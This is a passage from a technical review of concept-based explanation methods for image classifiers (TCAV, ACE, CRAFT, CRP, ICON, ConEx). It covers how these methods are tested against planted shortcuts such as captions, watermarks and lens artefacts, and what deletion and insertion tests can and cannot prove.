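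The second measure is more informative, but only when its results are compared with those for the random autoencoder. On the bird data, a linear model predicted most of the variation in the human-chosen concepts' scores from random coefficients. This resembles the earlier finding that probes can decode colours and shapes from untrained networks. Agreement between individual concepts is low throughout, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The trained autoencoder preserved much of the information in the human-chosen concepts but rarely represented each concept separately.

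The design of the autoencoder also affects the overlap. On the birds, coverage in the ResNet-50 was 0.25 for the TopK version, 0.54 for the archetypal version and 0.73 for the original version with a penalty. No version was best on all measures. Rocchi and colleagues found a good compromise with about twice as many concept vectors as the layer has dimensions. They treat the list of human-chosen concepts as a partial check because it reflects its writers' choices and errors. The network may still use an extracted concept that is not on the list.

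### A stable vector can be unused

The results on CAV variance concern only the activations of concept images and counterexamples, not the logit. Fifty arbitrary photographs, kept fixed as "concept" images, would usually give a CAV whose variance falls at the same $1/N$ rate as that of a CAV for stripes. NMF also uses only activations, so even a unique factorisation does not show that the concepts are meaningful or that they affect the logit.

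More data can make a misleading TCAV score look more convincing. Suppose a logit equals $a_1$, and grass changes only $a_2$. The correct vector for grass is $(0, 1)$, and moving along it doesn't change the logit. If the grass pictures happen to have slightly higher values of $a_1$ than the counterexamples, the CAV might converge to about $(0.01, 1)$. The sensitivity is then about 0.01 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. With few random images, the CAV's first entry would often be negative, and the score would switch between 0 and 1 from run to run. With many, the score is 1 in every run and passes the significance test, although grass has no effect on the logit.

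## Experiments in which the right answer is known

For most networks, nobody knows which concepts a correct explanation would contain. Researchers get around this by adding a feature to the training images, such as a caption or a watermark, and controlling how well it predicts the label. They then check whether a tool reports the feature for a network that relies on it, and whether it wrongly reports the feature for a network that doesn't.

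Planting a feature, such as the red triangles in Elements or the grey box in the CIFAR-10 pictures, doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, so researchers have to measure separately how much the network relies on it. They usually remove the feature from the test images, or add it to images of the wrong class, and see how much accuracy falls.

### Captions of varying reliability

Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each on pictures with a different level of caption noise, $p$. At $p = 0$, every caption matched its picture. At $p = 0.3$, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random word, such as "rabbit".

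The experiment used two concepts for each class. The image CAV came from pictures of the class, and the caption CAV came from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels. The networks' accuracy on pictures without captions served as an approximate ground truth for how much they relied on the image, and the TCAV scores followed it. For cabs, the networks stayed accurate without captions at every noise level, and the image concept had a high score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the image concept's score.

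This is good but limited evidence that a TCAV score can track what a network relies on. The paper shows the comparison for two of the three classes and uses a chart to show the match, without calculating how closely the scores and the accuracies agree.

The approximate truth is also one-sided. High accuracy without captions doesn't prove that the network ignores them, just as perfect accuracy on striped triangles didn't prove that red was irrelevant. If the picture and the caption each add 1 to the cab logit, and the network answers "cab" whenever the logit is above 0.5, it will classify every cab correctly without a caption, although the caption normally supplies half the logit. Pictures with deliberately wrong captions would be a better test.

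### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019) built a larger planted dataset, BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random places into scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. BAM has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene.

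Each image in BAM has an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train either an object classifier or a scene classifier. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so a dog determines the object label but gives no information about the scene. A tool fails the test if it rates dogs as equally important to both classifiers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, describes BAM's measures as comparing either two models on the same input or different inputs from the same dataset.

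BAM can also vary how useful a feature is. A feature's commonality, $k$, is the share of classes in which it appears in every image. If dogs appear in all pictures of bamboo forests and nowhere else, $k$ is 0.1 and a dog identifies the scene. At $k = 0.3$, a dog narrows the choice to three scenes, and at $k = 1$ it gives no information. The importance of dogs should therefore fall as $k$ rises. Only the order of the importance scores is known in advance, not their exact values, and a network that recognises bamboo easily may ignore the dog even when $k$ is 0.1.

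*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) warns that results from only ten objects and ten scenes may not generalise well, and extends the dataset to 80 objects and 100 scenes. Ensuring that the intended answer was correct proved hard. The researchers had to filter the cut-out objects, many of which were unrecognisable scraps, and the scenes, some of which already contained objects. They tested only saliency methods on the extended dataset, so their results aren't evidence about concept tools.

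### ICON: analysing concepts together

TCAV and linear probes examine one concept at a time. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that this causes false alarms. If a model that diagnoses brain disease relies on the patient's sex, a tool may also flag income, simply because income and sex are correlated in the images used for the audit. Their alternative, ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), asks how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains once the other concepts and the class label are taken into account. It works as follows:

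1. The user labels a few hundred images with all available concepts and the class. ICON puts these labels and the layer's activations on a common scale.
2. A statistical method called partial least squares finds the weighted combination of labels and the weighted combination of units that vary together most strongly. ICON subtracts this pair and repeats the search until a new pair adds very little.
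3. Within each pair, ICON gives the label with the largest weight credit for all the variance it can explain. The next label gets credit only for what the first left unexplained, and so on.
4. ICON adds up each label's credit over all pairs. These totals and the unexplained share $\sigma^2$ sum to 1:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

Suppose a unit's activation follows the patient's sex exactly, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Considered alone, income appears to explain $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the unit's variance, although the unit doesn't respond to income. ICON first attributes 100% of the variance to sex, which leaves none for income.

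The same rule can hide a concept that matters. Suppose the activation is $x_1 + 0.9x_2$, where both concepts have a variance of 1 and their correlation is again 0.6. The total variance is $1 + 0.81 + 1.08 = 2.89$, of which the first concept can explain 2.37. It gets 82% of the credit and the second gets 18%, although their weights are almost equal. If the weights were 0.9 and 1 instead, the shares would swap. Rane and colleagues chose the rule to reduce false alarms and call it a convention for screening. If a concept is listed with a stronger, correlated one, a low ICON score is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

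### The test on synthetic images

To have a known right answer, Rane and colleagues used ToyBrains, a simulator that draws small images of coloured shapes. They defined 100 candidate concepts, of which only 15 influence the images. The other 85 can't affect what the network computes, so their true importance is zero. Sixty of the 85 have a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with a concept that does influence the images.

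The experiment involved training 90 small networks and comparing ICON with seven other methods: linear probes, two kinds of CAV and four statistical measures of importance. Each method received 500 images and 30 of the 100 concepts. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true shares of importance and a method's estimates. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the estimates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2.

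| Layer | Error of ICON | Lowest error of any other method |
|---|---|---|
| First dense layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Second dense layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Marginal R² is the share of variance that a concept explains by itself. Partial R² is the drop in explained variance when that concept is left out of a regression on all the concepts.

Correlation between concepts accounted for much of the difference. As an irrelevant concept's correlation with a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, its importance as measured by linear probes grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. ICON was also more accurate with long lists of concepts. With all 100 concepts, its error in the second dense layer was still about 0.20, while the other methods had errors between 0.40 and 0.85. Partial R² could match ICON there, but it needed about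 5,000 images instead of 250.

### Does the test favour ICON?

The paper's abstract says that probes and CAVs measure whether a concept is decodable from a layer, which would be an unfair description of TCAV. However, the methods section shows that the comparison does use TCAV's gradient-based score. For a TCAV score $q$, the baseline called CAV-classic is

$$\frac{|q - 0.5|}{0.5}$$

so scores of 0 and 1 both count as maximum importance and 0.5 counts as none. The second CAV baseline, CAV-signal, does the same with pattern CAVs. Neither includes TCAV's significance test, which would have removed some of the scores.

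The definition of the truth is a bigger problem. The researchers set a concept to each of its possible values in the simulator and measured how much the layer's average activation changed:

$$\mathrm{Imp}_{\text{true}}(z) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[H \mid do(z)]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}$$

Here $H$ is the layer's activation and $do(z)$ means that the experimenter sets the concept $z$. This is a sound measure of how strongly a layer encodes a concept, and ICON estimates a quantity of this kind. TCAV estimates the concept's effect on the logit, which can be quite different.

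Suppose a layer has ten units with equal variance, nine that respond to grass and one that responds to stripes, and the logit depends only on the stripes unit. The definition above gives grass an importance of 0.9 and stripes 0.1. A tool that correctly reported that the prediction depends only on stripes would have an error of 0.9.

Similarly, in the first dense layer of the simulation's networks, 72–84% of the true importance belongs to concepts that are visible in the images but irrelevant to the label. Their share falls to 1–2% at the logit, so the networks hardly use them. A measure that perfectly captured how much the networks use each concept would therefore have an error of about 0.7 or more in that layer, twice ICON's.

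Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of the CAVs and probes partly reflect a difference in scale. The fairer comparison is with the statistical measures, which, like ICON, divide up a layer's variance, and ICON clearly beats them in the two dense layers. The simulation shows that ICON is good at finding what a layer encodes when concepts are correlated, but not that TCAV is bad at finding what a network uses.

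### False alarms on skin images

The second test comes closer to measuring how much a network uses a feature. The researchers pasted an artefact that imitates a microscope lens into a percentage of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs of skin conditions. They trained ten VGG-16 networks, varying that percentage from 0 to 90. The lens raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points when 10% of the melanoma images had it, and by 7.0 points when 90% did.

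ICON tracked this increase. In the clean network, the lens accounted for almost none of the variance in the logits that ICON attributed to artefacts and classes, compared with 43% in the network with the most lenses in its training data. Early layers encoded the lens in both the clean network and one trained with 40% lenses, but only the latter still encoded it in the logits.

To test for false alarms, Rane and colleagues audited the clean network, which had never seen a lens in training, with images in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. In a separate test, they used a timestamp that no network had seen. They converted each method's scores into shares that add up to 100% across nine artefacts and nine classes:

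| Method | Lens in the clean network | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Linear probe | Up to 12%, rising with the correlation | Rises with the correlation |
| CAV-classic (TCAV) | Stays high, with no steady trend | Between 0.5% and 11% |
| CAV-signal (pattern CAVs) | Stays high, with no steady trend | About 9% |

If all 18 scores were equal, each would have a 5.6% share, so 9% for the timestamp is not a strong warning, though it is far from zero. The large variation in CAV-classic's results between very similar sets of audit images is a more practical problem, because a user who ran only one audit could get almost any answer in that range.

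### Why correlation misleads a CAV

The lens appeared only in melanoma images, so comparing images with and without it also compares melanoma with other conditions. Suppose a layer has one unit that is 1 for melanoma and 0 otherwise, and another that does the same for the lens. The melanoma logit equals the first unit, so the network ignores the lens. If a fifth of the audit images show melanoma, the pattern CAV for the lens works out as follows:

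| | Lens in 10% of melanoma images | Lens in 90% of melanoma images |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between lens and melanoma | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Melanoma among images with the lens | 100% | 100% |
| Melanoma among images without it | 18% | 2% |
| Difference between the average activations | (0.82, 1) | (0.98, 1) |

As with red and triangles in Elements, a step along either CAV is partly a step towards the correlated concept, here melanoma, so the TCAV score is 1 even though the network doesn't use the lens. The two correlations are close to the 0.30 and 0.94 in the actual experiment, which may explain why the CAV scores were already high at the lowest correlation. A linear probe's score instead rises steadily, because the more strongly lens and melanoma are correlated, the better the probe can predict one from the layer's traces of the other.

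Computing the CAV within a single class partly solves this problem. If both groups contain only melanoma images, the difference in the example becomes (0, 1), and the concept sensitivity is 0. Delzer and Bender (2026) recommend doing this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The pattern CAVs in the ICON paper compare all images that have an artefact with all those that don't, so the false alarms are not evidence against CAVs computed within a class. Even within a class, a small error in the CAV's direction can produce a high score, as in the earlier example with grass.

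Rane and colleagues also assumed that the lens's true importance was zero for a network that had never seen one. Such a network can't have learned to associate a lens with melanoma, but pasting one into an image may still change the logit, for example by covering part of the skin. They could have checked this by comparing the clean network's logits for the same images with and without the lens. ICON's result suggests that the effect was small, since the lens explained less than 1% of the variance in the logits even when its correlation with melanoma was low.

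### ICON on brain scans

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two models of brain scans, where nobody knows the right answer, and checked the results by other means. The first model distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge drink, with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, while a linear probe also pointed to several health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The model lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing, which supports ICON's finding.

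The second model estimated a person's age. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to actual age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined. The probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. A statistical test checked whether each of eight concepts was related to the prediction beyond age and the other candidates. Only three passed, and they were the three that ICON ranked highest after age. This agreement is limited support for ICON, because the test measures much the same thing. Neither comparison included CAVs, since the standard versions can't handle a mixture of yes-or-no concepts and continuous ones such as blood pressure.

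### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In the lens and caption experiments, the researchers told the tool which feature to test. A TCAV user can't do this for a shortcut they don't suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined this problem for saliency maps, concept activation methods and methods that rank training images by their influence, and concluded that such explanations may not help. Been Kim co-authored both this paper and the TCAV paper. The 2022 paper also cites an earlier study in which saliency methods were ineffective for artefacts that people can't see in the image.

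Delzer and Bender tried to use clustering to separate images with a planted shortcut from those without it, including groups of only ten images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on nine versions of five datasets, each version with a known shortcut. For eight versions, they used only 1,000 images and made the shortcut agree with the label in nearly all images of at least one class. They computed relevance values with CRP, using zennit-crp, and then grouped the images by these values with SpRAy.

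This produced usable groups in five of the nine versions. It worked almost perfectly for Squares, a set of synthetic images in which background brightness revealed the label. In one version of Smiling, where the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, only 13 of the 42 images the researchers put into the two rare groups belonged there. For Blond, where the shortcut was the person's gender, they found no usable groups.

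Even for the successful results, automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers tried many layers and settings and drew the boundaries by hand in ViRelAy. They knew what they were looking for, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced all of the results. The experiment tests CRP only as an input to clustering, so it can't show whether a person reading CRP's heatmaps and channel rankings would have found the shortcuts.

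Neither Delzer and Bender nor Rane and colleagues tested ACE or CRAFT. Both tools return unnamed groups of image pieces, so a test with a planted shortcut would need a rule for deciding whether a group represents that shortcut. The experimenter knows which pieces contain the shortcut, so a simple rule would be to check whether any concept's coefficient separates those pieces from the rest.

### Removing a planted shortcut with a CAV

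Delzer and Bender also used CAVs to correct the networks, which indirectly tests whether a CAV captures a shortcut that the network uses. They computed the CAVs from the true shortcut labels and compared two methods. P-ClArC replaces the part of each activation that lies along the CAV, $v$, with its average value for images without the shortcut:

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v + (v \cdot z)\,v$$

Here $z$ is the average activation of those images. If $v = (1, 0)$ and $z = (1, 3)$, the activation $(5, 2)$ becomes $(1, 2)$. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on the squared concept sensitivity instead of editing the activation.

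The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and shortcut. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut would get about 50%. Group DRO, which doesn't use a concept vector, is included for comparison. It gives more weight in training to the groups that the network gets wrong. Where a dataset has two versions, the results are for the one with the stronger shortcut.

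| Dataset | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 51.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Colour cast of a hospital's images | 55.3 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Blond | Gender | 72.7 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Follicles (ovarian tissue) | Size of the follicle | 72.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 |

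The large gains on Squares suggest that the CAVs captured something the network relied on. But both methods also retrained part of the network, with settings chosen for their accuracy on labelled validation images, and this may account for some of the gains. Group DRO, which doesn't use CAVs, did slightly better than P-ClArC on two of the five datasets. CFKD, which Bender helped develop, trains the network on edited images and was the most consistently successful method in the study.

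### Planted features and natural ones

Most planted features are simpler than the shortcuts people worry about. A caption or a lens looks much the same in every image, but gender shows in hair, make-up, face shape and many other details, none of which is conclusive alone. Delzer and Bender's clustering got worse as the shortcuts became more complex, and correcting the network with CAVs barely helped on Blond. A tool that finds a watermark may therefore still miss a natural shortcut, but if it can't find the watermark, it will probably miss subtler features too.

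The data may also contain shortcuts other than the planted one. On Blond, the clustering often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, all from one class. Delzer and Bender had to count these groups as failures because they had no labels for either feature, but the networks may well have been using both.

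## Audits of real models and the deletion tests behind them

An ordinary trained model has no known correct explanation against which researchers can check a surprising concept. The most direct check is to change the image or the activation and see whether the prediction changes. Researchers have done this for some of the best-known findings from the four tools, but others rest on agreement with earlier studies or on an expert's judgement.

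### Gender, race and eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception-V3, using concepts for colours, textures, objects, gender and race. Many results were unsurprising, such as red being important for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. But the networks also seemed sensitive to gender and race. The concept "female" had a high score for the class "apron", and one racial group stood out for "ping-pong ball". The signal for race was stronger in layers closer to the output.

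Evidence from outside the networks' computation supports these findings. An earlier study had linked ping-pong balls to the same group. TCAV ranked arms as the most important concept for "dumbbell", and an older synthesised picture of a dumbbell had included an arm holding it. Agreement between methods provides some support, but the methods may share a weakness. The CAV for "female" may partly represent long hair or kitchens, if these are common in the example pictures. Kim and colleagues report no test in which they edited a photograph or an activation. One such test would be to edit a photograph so that a man wears the apron instead of a woman, then compare the logits for the two versions.

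The TCAV paper also covers a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant feature had a low one. For grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also scored high. This fitted the model's frequent error of grading mild cases as 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

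The match is suggestive, but the score doesn't explain the error because it covers only the grade 1 logit. The model chooses grade 2 over grade 1 when the grade 2 logit is higher, so the error depends on how much the aneurysms raise each logit. Suppose each aneurysm raises the grade 1 logit by 1 and the grade 2 logit by 2. Each one then raises the grade 2 logit by 1 relative to the grade 1 logit. If the developers removed only the effect on grade 1, that difference would grow to 2, and the model would overgrade more cases. Painting over the aneurysms in the misgraded photographs would show whether they cause the error, but the paper reports no such test.

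### Removing and stitching pieces of pictures

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts by editing images. They took 1,000 validation images from the 100 classes they had analysed, cut each one into segments, and assigned every segment to the concept it most resembled. They then removed the concepts in order of their TCAV scores. After they removed the top five, the network misclassified over 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Showing only the top five concepts restored accuracy to about 80% of its original level.

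For comparison, the ACE paper also reports results for removing and adding concepts in random order and from least to most important. These comparisons control for the number of concepts but not for their area. If the top concepts for a dog cover most of its body and the bottom ones cover patches of sky, removing the top ones takes away much more of the dog. The test also pools all the classes, so it can't confirm a particular finding, such as the importance of jerseys for "basketball".

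A second experiment comes closer to doing so. For each class, the researchers made 100 collages by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network recognised more than 80% of the collages in 20 classes, and more than 40% in over half of the classes. (The paper gives the chance level as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%.) Jerseys seemed to be enough for the network to recognise "basketball", and patches of zebra skin for "zebra".

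This is good evidence that the jersey finding reflects the network as well as the many jerseys in its training photographs. The network uses jerseys as evidence for basketball even without a court or player around them, but it may not need them to predict basketball. A photograph of a ball on an empty court would test that, since it has no jerseys and no hole where they were deleted.

### Switching off the watermark channels

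Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to examine a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. In a late layer of a VGG-16, the most relevant channels in the watermark's region were those that detect written characters. The researchers set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The channels supported the prediction, but removing them did not change the predicted class. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network also relies on legitimate features and can recognise a safe without a watermark.

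That is a reasonable reading for this photograph, but it doesn't rule out that the network uses the shortcut. Suppose the "safe" logit is $\min(3, w + d)$, where $w$ is the evidence from the watermark and $d$ the evidence from the door and dial. If both are 3, setting either one to zero leaves the logit at 3. Yet a picture of a mop with the same watermark would also get a "safe" logit of 3. The other channels in the layer may also have carried some of the watermark. Painting over the watermark in the photograph would remove all of it, and pasting it onto other photographs would show whether it can cause errors. The paper also mentions another example in which a prediction depended strongly on an artefact, so the result for this safe doesn't hold in general.

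The researchers then searched for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, was highly relevant. They found "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", all of which have photographs with similar watermarks, often too faint to notice. This search is one of CRP's most useful results, because it led from one suspicious photograph to a fault in the dataset that people can verify by looking. It is less certain that the network needs the watermark in these classes, because the researchers used CRP's own heatmaps to confirm that the channel's relevance came from the watermark.

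Channel 361 detects the threads of spider webs as well as pumas' whiskers. Deleting it altogether could therefore harm classes that use it legitimately, and Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the affected classes separately.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows how the logit falls as one removes concepts in order of importance. An insertion curve starts with no concepts and shows how the logit rises as one adds them. A good ranking makes both curves steep. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

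In the earlier CRAFT example, stripes contributed 3 to the zebra logit and grass contributed 1. If we join the points with straight lines and give the horizontal axis a length of 1, the areas are:

| Ranking | Logit during deletion | Area | Logit during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes first | 4, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| Grass first | 4, 3, 0 | 2.5 | 0, 1, 4 | 1.5 |

Fel and colleagues computed such curves for CRAFT on more than 100,000 images. They removed concepts from the reconstructed activation instead of removing pixels from the image, so they didn't have to choose replacement pixels. Ranking the concepts by Sobol index instead of TCAV score gave a steeper insertion curve and, as mentioned earlier, faster deletion. The same held when they extracted the concepts with principal component analysis and two other methods.

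Ties may account for part of the difference, since stripes and grass both have a TCAV score of 1 in the example. The comparison uses the same concept bank for both rankings, so it tests the ranking and not the concepts. Poor concepts can produce steep curves. If one vector stood for "zebra on grass" and contained the whole activation $(2, 1, 2)$, while a second was unused, the first deletion step would reduce the logit from 4 to 0. The area would be 1.0, better than the 1.5 for separate stripes and grass, although the explanation is less informative.

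The curves also start from the reconstruction, from which the network may make a different prediction, as in the FACE paper's example.

### What a deletion test proves

Let $a$ be an activation, $v$ a concept vector of length 1 and $h$ the part of the network that computes the logit. A simple deletion test removes the part of the activation along $v$,

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

and compares $h(a')$ with $h(a)$. If the two differ, the logit depends on how much of $v$ the activation contains. This is evidence of use, which a probe's accuracy can't provide. It also covers a larger change than the concept sensitivity, so it can detect a concept whose effect has levelled off.

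The deletion test doesn't show that $v$ is correctly labeled, since deleting a "horse" CAV that partly represents meadows also removes some meadow information. Even the narrower conclusion that the prediction depends on $v$ requires some caution.

One difficulty is that the edited activation may be unlike any that a real image produces. Suppose two channels detect the left and right edges of a stripe and always have equal values in photographs. Suppose also that the logit is

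$$h(a) = 4 - 3\,|a_1 - a_2|$$

which a few ReLU units can compute. Every photograph has a logit of 4, whatever its stripes look like. If both channels are at 1 and a researcher sets the first to zero, the logit drops to 1, so the channel seems important. If the researcher sets both to zero, the logit returns to 4. The first result is a true statement about the function $h$, but it describes a state that never occurs in practice. Replacing the channel with its average value is often gentler than setting it to zero. With an average of 0.5, the logit here would drop to 2.5 instead of 1, which is still misleading.

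Removing parts of an image also takes it outside the training distribution, because networks rarely see photographs with holes in them. This weakens deletion tests more than insertion tests. Almost any damage can turn a correct prediction into one of 999 wrong ones, so a failure after deletion may have little to do with the concept. A network is much less likely to predict the right class out of 1,000 by accident. ACE's collages look nothing like photographs, yet the network recognised most of them in 20 classes, so these correct predictions are better evidence than the misclassifications after removal.

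Deletion tests are also difficult because concept vectors are rarely at right angles to each other. For example, suppose the vectors are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an image contains only the second concept, so $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. Deleting the first concept leaves $(0, 0.8)$. The dot product with $v_2$ falls from 1 to 0.64, so the deletion removes 36% of a concept that the researcher meant to keep. If the logit depends only on the second concept, it will still fall, and the first concept will seem to matter although the image doesn't contain it.

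One can correct for this by using the activation $(0, 1.25)$ instead. Its dot product is 0 with $v_1$ and 1 with $v_2$, so it removes the first concept and fully preserves the second, but it is 25% longer than the original. If the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.9, the corrected activation would be about $(0, 2.3)$, more than twice the original length. The more closely two concepts are related, the further one has to move from real activations to separate them.

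Two quick controls help. One is to delete a random direction, scaled to change the activation by as much as deleting the concept does, and check that the logit falls less. The other is to run the procedure with nothing deleted. If the prediction still changes, the editing method caused the change.

### Scores that resemble the test

Deletion tests also favour importance scores that are themselves based on deletion. CRAFT computes its Sobol indices by randomly reducing the concepts' coefficients, and the deletion test reduces the same coefficients to zero. TCAV scores are computed from gradients instead. CRAFT's better curves therefore show that masking predicts the effect of masking more accurately than gradients do. This is useful for predicting what would happen without a concept, but it is not independent evidence that the Sobol ranking matches the network's reasoning.

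The same concern applies to ConEx, a newer method that Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) test on ImageNet and other datasets. The language model GPT-4o generates visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. ConEx computes a pattern CAV for each attribute, using segments of other attributes as counterexamples. To avoid the grey filler that ACE uses, it carries each segment's outline through the layers of a convolutional network and ignores everything outside that outline. It then draws a heatmap by combining the concept's locations with relevance from LRP.

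To weight the concepts for class $c$, ConEx sets the regions of the image that show concept $k$ to zero and measures the relative drop in the class probability:

$$w_k = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus k)}{p_c(x) + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the weight is about 0.67. The final saliency map is the weighted sum of the concept heatmaps. Elisha and colleagues then evaluate this map with insertion and deletion tests. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

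| Test | ConEx | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel insertion (higher is better) | 59.11 | 58.03 |
| Pixel deletion (lower is better) | 8.49 | 9.53 |
| Concept insertion (higher is better) | 51.20 | 48.16 |
| Concept deletion (lower is better) | 8.74 | 9.56 |

The first two rows compare ConEx with saliency methods, and the last two compare it with ACE, ICE and MCD, another concept method. ConEx came first in all four tests, but its weights were already based on the measured effect of masking parts of each image. Adding ConEx's concepts to GradCAM improved GradCAM's deletion score from 12.68 to 8.92. Better localisation and the weights may both have contributed to this gain.

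Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that masking pixels produces unfamiliar images, so they added a test on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which experimenters can change whole parts, such as the beak or the tail. ConEx again did best on all three measures, with scores of 0.78, 0.64 and 0.92 against 0.76, 0.61 and 0.88 for the best saliency method on each. This is better evidence than the pixel tests, although the margins are small. However, ConEx received the birds' parts as its concepts, and the benchmark scores explanations by these same parts, so the test provides little evidence about the concepts ConEx would have found by itself.

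ConEx's search for concepts may also miss shortcuts. A language model that lists the attributes of a safe is unlikely to mention a watermark, and ConEx selects concepts partly by how well they cover the object. Its explanations exclude spurious correlations, which Elisha and colleagues consider an advantage. In an audit this would be a fault, because a faithful explanation has to include the watermark if the model relies on it.

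### Sufficient and necessary sets of concepts

Deleting concepts one at a time can miss a dependence on several of them together. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore search for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that is enough for the model to make the same prediction when every other concept is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it meets the same condition.

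Suppose stripes add 3 to the zebra logit, a mane adds 2 and grass adds 1, and the network answers "zebra" whenever the logit is above 2.5. With all three, the logit is 6. The explanations are:

| Type | Set | Logit after erasing the rest or the set |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | Stripes | 3 |
| Abductive | Mane and grass | 3 |
| Contrastive | Stripes and mane | 1 |
| Contrastive | Stripes and grass | 2 |

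Erasing any single concept leaves a logit of at least 3, so testing concepts one at a time would never change the prediction. Each abductive set must also share a concept with each contrastive set, because otherwise erasing the contrastive set would leave a sufficient set intact. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this relationship to find both types of set together.

Canizales and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-18, a VGG-19 and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, using everyday pictures and satellite images. They used 150 to 300 concepts per model. They obtained the concept vectors without labelled images by passing descriptions of each concept through CLIP's text encoder. For the other two networks, they learned one linear map from activations to CLIP's space and another back.

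The researchers tried three ways to erase a concept. Their own method applies the correction described above, which removes the activation's components along the erased concepts and keeps its components along the others. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept. SpLiCE rewrites the activation as a combination of a few concept vectors and drops the unwanted ones. With the VGG-19, SpLiCE often changed the prediction even in the control, where nothing was erased, so the researchers didn't use it for that network.

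The method found many explanations, but a few covered most images. For all four groups of images in the main results, at least one erasure method needed no more than five explanations to cover every image. This is less impressive given how many explanations there were to choose from. For lakes that the VGG-19 had mistaken for pastures, one search found over 10,000 sufficient sets per image on average. However, the most common explanations in one half of a group were mostly also common in the other half. The most common explanations also covered a much smaller share of the images when the researchers mixed several groups. Both results suggest that the explanations reflect something specific to each group.

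For CLIP's correct predictions of "annual crop" in satellite images, the five explanations that covered the most images included "fairy" and "coal". CLIP may rely on odd associations, or the test may have pushed it into an odd state. When all but one of 150 concepts are removed from an activation, very little evidence for any class remains, so a small contribution from the last concept may decide between the ten classes. Canizales and colleagues also suggest that the many implausible concepts they found for the VGG-19 may come from the linear maps rather than the network.

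The claim that a set is sufficient also assumes that bringing back any of the erased concepts never overturns the prediction. Proving this would require testing every combination of the other concepts. With 300 concepts and a set of one, that means $2^{299}$ combinations. The researchers instead erase all the others at once. In the zebra example, the assumption fails if the image also contains water and water lowers the logit by 1. Stripes alone give 3, but stripes and water give 2, which is below the threshold.

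When the researchers tested the assumption by bringing back up to ten random concepts, it held in 53% to 99% of the checks on sufficient sets, depending on the model and the images. At the lower end, calling a set "sufficient" means little more than that it is enough when almost all other concepts are missing. The researchers prove that the contrastive explanations don't need the assumption. These explanations also change the activation less, because they erase only a few concepts, so they are safer for an audit than sufficient sets.

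### Testing each concept separately

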